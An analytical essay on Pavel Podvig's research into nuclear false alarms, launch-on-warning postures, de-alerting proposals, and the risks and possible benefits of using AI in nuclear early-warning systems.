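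This is the most relevant of the three to automation. If an operator's job were only to read sensor data, a better classifier could take it over and everyone would be safer. Petrov also considered whether an attack made sense that night and whether his equipment was good enough to believe. A classifier trained on sensor data would not assess either unless it were designed to. The 2025 paper does not apply this point to AI.

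Podvig's 2017 chapter took a less comforting view of the same evidence. In most of the serious false alarms he reviewed, including American ones, procedures helped but people also had to use their judgement. He called this "a major vulnerability of the system", because the alarms had involved circumstances nobody had planned for. Although human judgement worked in these cases, a system is not safe if it needs that judgement every time something unexpected happens.

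### Podvig on AI and the American alarms of 1980

After his 2019 talk, Podvig discussed AI and nuclear weapons again in a November 2023 post on the website of the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2023). The post centred on a series of American false alarms in June 1980. He wrote that the matter was more complex than keeping a human in the loop, since computers already process the information people use to make decisions. He suspected that AI might differ from older technology only in degree, but admitted that he had not reviewed the literature.

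A 47-cent computer chip caused the 1980 alarms. NORAD, the North American warning command, constantly sent other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, partly to check that the circuits worked. The chip randomly inserted the digit 2 into that message. At 2:25 on the morning of 3 June, a display at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, an officer there had ordered crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines.

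NORAD reported almost at once that no sensor had detected anything. The other centres could also see data directly from the satellites and some of the radars. Yet at 2:49 the duty officer at the Pentagon's command centre raised the alert to a Threat Assessment Conference, one step below bringing in the president, and two minutes later the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false reading. When the error came back on 6 June, the Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again, although by then everyone knew the system was producing false data.

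Podvig's main lesson was that "having a human in the loop does not really guarantee anything". Operators had checklists to follow, and none of the options let them say that they did not trust the display. He also blamed the procedures' underlying assumption that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute. He then asked readers to imagine that the display had shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI program instead of random numbers. A call to NORAD might not settle the question if NORAD did not know how the program had reached its assessment. He wrote that a human operator who could not reason as Petrov did about five missiles "won't really help you".

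Podvig judges the operators somewhat more harshly than the evidence warrants. According to a Senate report he used, staff at all the command posts were convinced during the alarm that the data were wrong, and the engine starts were reversible. Nobody came close to ordering a launch. People recognised the error but were slow to act on it, and that delay would be dangerous mainly in a system that allowed only minutes for a decision.

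The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) reported a similar concern among its advisers, that a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient if AI makes the information people rely on less trustworthy. An essay from the Irregular Warfare Center presents Petrov in the more familiar way, as the person who saved the world in 1983, and warns that military AI is faster and more opaque than his console and presents its outputs with more confidence. Podvig shares the concern about opacity, but his account of 1983 gives less reason to think that everything depended on one officer. His account of 1980 also weakens the case that putting another officer in Petrov's position would be enough.

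### Limits of the incident record

Podvig describes the documentary evidence on Soviet accidents as "virtually nonexistent". Most of what he knows comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, one of which dates what seems to be the Petrov alarm to July 1983. He is still fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known. This is hard to check, especially since he wrote in 2017 that the details of the 1995 alarm had never been made public. The American record is fuller, but before June 1980 NORAD did not log false messages produced by its own computers and communications equipment, though it thought these occurred two or three times a year.

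Historians also have no false alarm that led to nuclear war to compare with those that did not, so it is hard to tell whether good judgement, sound procedure or luck prevented war. They cannot calculate a failure rate from five incidents without knowing the total number of alarms. In a chapter on estimating the risk of nuclear use, Scouras treats historical cases as an essential foundation but combines them with other methods, since no single method is adequate.

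The record is especially poor evidence about distrust, because every alarm was false. An officer who dismissed them all without checking would have been right every time. The record therefore cannot show how often sceptical operators would have rejected a warning of a real attack. A military deciding whether to replace them with AI would want to know that too, though a missed warning would matter much less to a state that was prepared to wait for explosions before retaliating.

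## Accident theory, better warning technology and human control

Podvig explains the variety of false alarms with the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", failures that designers cannot remove from a system whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled. Complex interaction means small faults can combine in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators may not understand at the time. Tight coupling means each step follows quickly from the one before, leaving little slack for catching an error. Extra safety devices may not help, because each is one more part that can fail or interact with the rest.

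### Why Podvig applies the theory to nuclear command

In a review of Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control*, a book about American nuclear accidents, Podvig (2014) complained that people use Perrow's terms for any sufficiently complicated system, but he thought they did fit nuclear command. Fairly simple technical measures can keep a warhead from exploding by accident, but a command system also depends on people making decisions in circumstances they cannot predict or control. He relied on the political scientist Scott Sagan, who had concluded in *The Limits of Safety* that the American and Soviet arsenals were complex and tightly coupled.

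One of Podvig's examples is 11 September 2001, when Russian bombers were flying towards the United States in an exercise. US Strategic Command was loading nuclear bombs onto aircraft at three bases for its own exercise, and NORAD had planned an exercise simulating a bomber attack from the former Soviet Union. Russia grounded its bombers once it understood the situation, and the Americans cancelled their exercises. Even so, an American fighter pilot who saw the Pentagon burning assumed at first that a Russian cruise missile had hit it, according to testimony Podvig quotes in his 2006 paper.

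The same paper describes an American false alarm of 9 November 1979, when tapes simulating a massive Soviet strike got into the computers that processed radar data. The Strategic Air Command recognised the mistake by checking the satellites, which worked separately. Podvig thinks it "quite possible" that the command would have decided to retaliate if the tapes had affected both channels. That is speculation, but it illustrates why keeping the two sources separate was an important safeguard. Podvig does not make this point about AI himself, but a program that merged satellite and radar data into one assessment could remove that safeguard, since a single fault might then corrupt both.

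The theory predicts that accidents will happen but not how often, and no false alarm has yet led to a nuclear launch. Podvig words his claim cautiously. In 2014 he wrote that nuclear command "might be" the kind of system Perrow described, and in his 2017 chapter for Borrie and colleagues that it "appears to be". He also accepts Sagan's view that a country could in theory build a deterrent immune to such accidents, but doubts that existing political and military institutions could do so.

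The theory also fits some nuclear postures better than others. A force that waits for nuclear explosions before launching has more time between the alarm and the launch order, so it is less tightly coupled than one prepared to launch on warning. If Podvig is right about Soviet procedure, the Soviet system was less prone to a normal accident than his general argument implies.

### Why a better warning system may be more dangerous

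Podvig argued in 2006 that helping Russia repair its early-warning system could make matters worse. Many specialists had proposed such help after the Soviet collapse because they feared the decaying system would mistake something harmless for an attack. But the decline had been slow and well understood, so Russian officers had had time to lose confidence in the equipment and adjust their procedures. A sudden upgrade would restore their confidence, perhaps more than the improvement justified, and they would have no experience with the upgraded system to correct their judgment.

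Podvig thought the American system was less likely than Russia's to produce a serious false alarm, but that its operators might not question one that looked credible. The overall probability of a mistaken launch could therefore be higher in the United States.

A better warning system makes a mistaken launch more likely only if leaders' willingness to act on a false alarm rises by a larger factor than the number of false alarms falls. For example, suppose an old system gives ten serious false alarms a decade and leaders would act on one in a thousand. The expected number of mistaken launches is 0.01 per decade. If a better system gives only one such alarm a decade but leaders would act on one in fifty, the expected number doubles to 0.02. Podvig does not estimate either change.

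The nuclear record contains only limited evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without questioning it. The American alarms of 1980 came from the system Podvig considers more trusted, yet staff at all the command posts concluded that the data were wrong. His argument is most persuasive for new or recently upgraded equipment, which would include the first AI tools in a warning centre.

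On his blog, Podvig has continued to treat the loss of warning equipment calmly. In December 2025, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2025) reported that Russia might have only one working early-warning satellite of its current type, down from three in March, and called this "not necessarily a cause for alarm" because Russia relies on satellites less than the United States does. Two weeks later, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026) said that the satellites might be working after all. Podvig had judged them by a change in their orbits that had been a good indicator of failure in an older generation of satellites.

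Podvig's example of a new sensor causing trouble is from 3 September 2013, when the United States was considering an attack on Syria. He wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (Podvig 2013) that a new Russian radar at Armavir detected two objects flying east from the Mediterranean north of Benghazi. They were apparently the body and warhead of a Silver Sparrow, a target missile that Israel had launched to test its Arrow missile defences. Israel acknowledged the test a few hours later. The missile was on its first flight, and the radar could see it because it flew higher than its predecessors.

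In the 2017 chapter, Podvig wrote that the detection prompted Russia to put the General Staff's command centre on high alert. Without the new radar, Russia would not have noticed the test. His first account, in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2013), was less alarming. He wrote that the Russian military seemed to know exactly what had happened, and that the announcement of the alert might have been part of the "theater" Moscow staged around the event. The 2017 chapter leaves out this doubt. The incident shows that a new sensor gives people more events to misread, but it is weak evidence that anyone came close to misreading this test.

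Podvig worried that measures meant to reassure could also cause alarm. If each country put sensors beside the other's missile silos, a sensor that stopped transmitting might suggest tampering. If they shared warning data, one side might report an attack that the other side's data did not show. He also thought that governments might take greater risks in a crisis if they believed good warning would keep it under control. He conceded that warning could reassure a leader that no attack was under way or help identify who had launched one. In 2006 he called these benefits marginal, but by 2017 he allowed that having no warning at all would also create considerable risk.

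### How long leaders would have

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target. The 2017 chapter cites an estimate that an American president would have at most eight of those minutes to decide on a retaliatory launch. A Russian president would have much less time, and in some scenarios the missiles would arrive before deliberations could begin.

Geography explains most of the difference. It gives Russia later radar warning and also lets American submarines fire from close to Russian territory, with a flight time of 15 minutes or less, while Russian submarine-launched missiles would need about 25 minutes to reach their targets. In 2006 Russia's satellites could not detect launches from the Pacific.

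A Russian president with no time to decide before impact could still retaliate afterwards, so the short deadline is a danger mainly if Russia intends to launch on warning. Podvig's position on that has varied. The 2017 chapter says that both countries' postures include the option. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019) says "we don't really know" whether Russia has it today. President Putin had described a scenario that looked like launch on warning, but Podvig was skeptical because better equipment could not change the geography.

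### Why 500 warheads a side would not be enough

A popular proposal in the 2000s was for each side to keep only about 500 warheads ready for immediate launch. Some supporters argued that neither country could then destroy the other's forces in a first strike, so neither would need to launch on warning. Podvig tested this by modelling surprise attacks with the forces of 2005 and with two possible Russian forces of about 500 warheads, one relying on missiles in silos and the other on mobile missiles.

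For an attack on a silo, he calculated the probability that one warhead would destroy it as

$$P_1 = 0.9\,(1 - 2^{-(R/C)^2})$$

where *R* is the distance within which the explosion would destroy the silo, and *C* is the radius of the circle in which half the warheads would land. The factor of 0.9 allows for one missile in ten failing. He assumed that all silos could withstand a pressure of 100 atmospheres. The W88, an American submarine-launched warhead, had an *R* of 320 metres and a *C* of 100 metres, which gives a probability of 0.90, almost entirely limited by reliability. With two warheads per silo, and a 5 percent chance that the first explosion would destroy the second warhead, the probability rose to 0.985.

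For mobile missiles, Podvig made the bolder assumption that the attacker would know where every group on patrol was. He supposed that seven of Russia's 31 mobile regiments would be on patrol, divided into 21 groups. The attacker would then need five or six warheads per group to cover the roughly 40 km of road where it might have moved. The other regiments would be in their garrisons, and the attacker would fire two warheads at each garrison. Without knowing where the patrols were, the attacker would need about 2,000 warheads to cover just one deployment area.

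The table adds up his results for land-based missiles. The Russian figures are for an American first strike, and the American figures are for a Russian one.

| Forces | Russian missiles before | Russian missiles surviving | American missiles before | American missiles surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 forces | 524 | about 7 | 500 | about 116 |
| 500 warheads, mainly in silos | 140 | about 2 | 116 | about 6 |
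| 500 warheads, mainly mobile | 329 | about 4 | 116 | about 28 |

He assumed that no Russian submarines or bombers would survive. The United States would keep 192 submarine-launched missiles in every case because eight of its submarines would be at sea. It would also have 233 to 296 warheads left after attacking the smaller Russian forces, which he judged enough for the other targets, including command centres, ports and air bases.

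The cut would leave Russia worse off because the United States would have fewer Russian missiles to destroy and would still have enough accurate warheads to destroy them. His figures imply that the number of surviving Russian land-based warheads would fall from about 29 to between five and seven. If Russia kept its missiles on alert for fear of a disarming strike, it would have at least as much reason to do so after the cut.

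The result depends on Russia reducing its forces as Podvig expected. Russia could have made a first strike much harder by putting one warhead on each silo missile or by sending more submarines to sea, but he thought its military would reject both. He also warned against reading the tables as proof that a disarming strike would work, as Keir Lieber and Daryl Press had done. The figures are averages meant for comparing forces, and they apply only if the attacker achieves complete surprise and finds every mobile missile. About 1 percent of mobile launchers survive in this model. The Soviet military estimated that about 15 percent of its own would survive, probably because it did not assume so perfect an attack.

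### Podvig's remedies and their limits

If better sensors and smaller alert forces do not solve the problem, the remaining option is to end launch on warning and take nuclear forces off high alert, which Podvig prefers in the 2017 chapter. He thinks this could improve the situation "dramatically", although removing the time pressure would not rule out every miscalculation. But launch on warning has proved very hard to give up, and he doubts that governments would abandon high alert without a deeper change in nuclear policy.

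In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to remove targeting data from their missiles, and either country could also decide privately never to launch on warning. Podvig objected in 2006 that such steps are not enough because they leave the technical capability in place, so leaders could reverse them within minutes if an alarm looked serious.

Physically taking missiles off alert creates a different problem. In a crisis, each side might race to ready its missiles, and whichever finished first would have an opportunity to strike. In 2006 Podvig proposed keeping the whole force off alert most of the time without revealing when. An attacker could never be sure of finding the missiles unready, and neither side would have to start a visible race. He noted that bombers were no longer on high alert and that submarines on patrol could be considered off alert too, which left mainly the land-based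 missiles to take off alert.

The idea is clever but would be hard to carry out. Podvig admitted that it would probably need new technical measures, and that designing them might require secret knowledge of the command systems. It would also work only if spies and satellites did not notice missiles going back on alert. If they did, the race could begin anyway, and neither side would have an agreed way to show what it was doing. The 2017 chapter mentions the danger of a race but does not repeat this solution.

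Podvig's last remedy is to reduce the role of nuclear weapons. Both the 2014 review and the 2017 chapter conclude that only eliminating nuclear weapons would make us safe from nuclear accidents. This follows from the belief that such accidents are inevitable, but it is of little help to a government choosing software for a warning centre next year.

Russia's published doctrine has since moved away from Podvig's first remedy. The 2020 version allowed nuclear use if Russia had reliable data that ballistic missiles were heading for Russia or its allies. In 2024, according to CISAC's *ATACMS, Storm Shadow and Nuclear Risk*, Russia extended this to a massive launch of other weapons, including aircraft, cruise missiles and drones. Under the wording in the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*, these weapons must also cross the Russian border.

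Podvig reads this as a clear indication that Russia might launch on warning data alone. He adds that Moscow may have written it to make an attacker less certain, and that it does not make launch on warning the preferred option. He told The Moscow Times (2024) that the revised doctrine had widened the range of scenarios for nuclear use but had "no automatic effect". Still, ending launch on warning would now require Russia to withdraw a right it has publicly claimed. The new trigger also places greater demands on the warning system, since many of the weapons it covers can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads.

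### Human control and AI in early warning

Governments have so far found it easier to agree on who gives the order than on when to launch. But Russia was not a party to the Biden–Xi pledge on human control, and reports about its system conflict. In *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, Khodorkovsky (2026) reported a Perimeter developer's claim that the modernised system could retaliate without a final human decision once activated in the relevant mode. Three days later, in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, Podvig (2026) responded to the wider press coverage of a command bunker in the Urals. He wrote that Russia had recently completed a significant upgrade there, but that nothing suggested it had changed the basic principles of its command system.

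The pledge leaves governments free to use AI in early warning, and there are good reasons to do so. A program that tracked the positions of the sun and the satellites could have cast doubt on the 1983 alarm at once. Software could also compare radar tracks with published notices. Before the 2013 test, Israel had warned pilots about an area of the central Mediterranean from 06:00 UTC on 3 September, and the Armavir radar detected the missile at 06:16. The notice mentioned only a "naval operation", so a match would not have proved the object harmless, but the officers would have had an innocent explanation to check.

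AI might also give leaders more time. Blair and Panofsky described a three-minute assessment by warning crews. If software cut that to a few seconds and the president received all the time saved, the president would have almost eleven minutes instead of eight. In Russia's worst cases the gain would be much smaller, because software cannot assess a missile until a sensor detects it.

Podvig's work suggests two objections to using machine learning in warning systems, though he has not made either about AI in these terms. Serious false alarms have tended to involve events that nobody had prepared for, and a machine-learning system is least likely to have suitable training data for such events. If the software removed most routine errors, officers would also have fewer chances to learn when to distrust it. These objections are more serious for a tool that declares an attack real than for one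 that only supplies reasons for doubt, such as a matching flight notice, and neither is a reason to reject the second kind.

Another inference from his reasoning is that a government should change its launch posture before relying on a formal human veto. He regards the need for human judgement as a weakness of the system as well as a safeguard. A president with eight minutes to decide and a high-confidence machine assessment could have full legal authority to refuse to launch but no independent grounds for doing so. If the procedure requires waiting for explosions before launching, the president gets evidence that does not depend on the software.

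The veto would still matter after such a change. Soviet leaders might have held back after a single accidental explosion, but a machine set to retaliate once it detected explosions could not.
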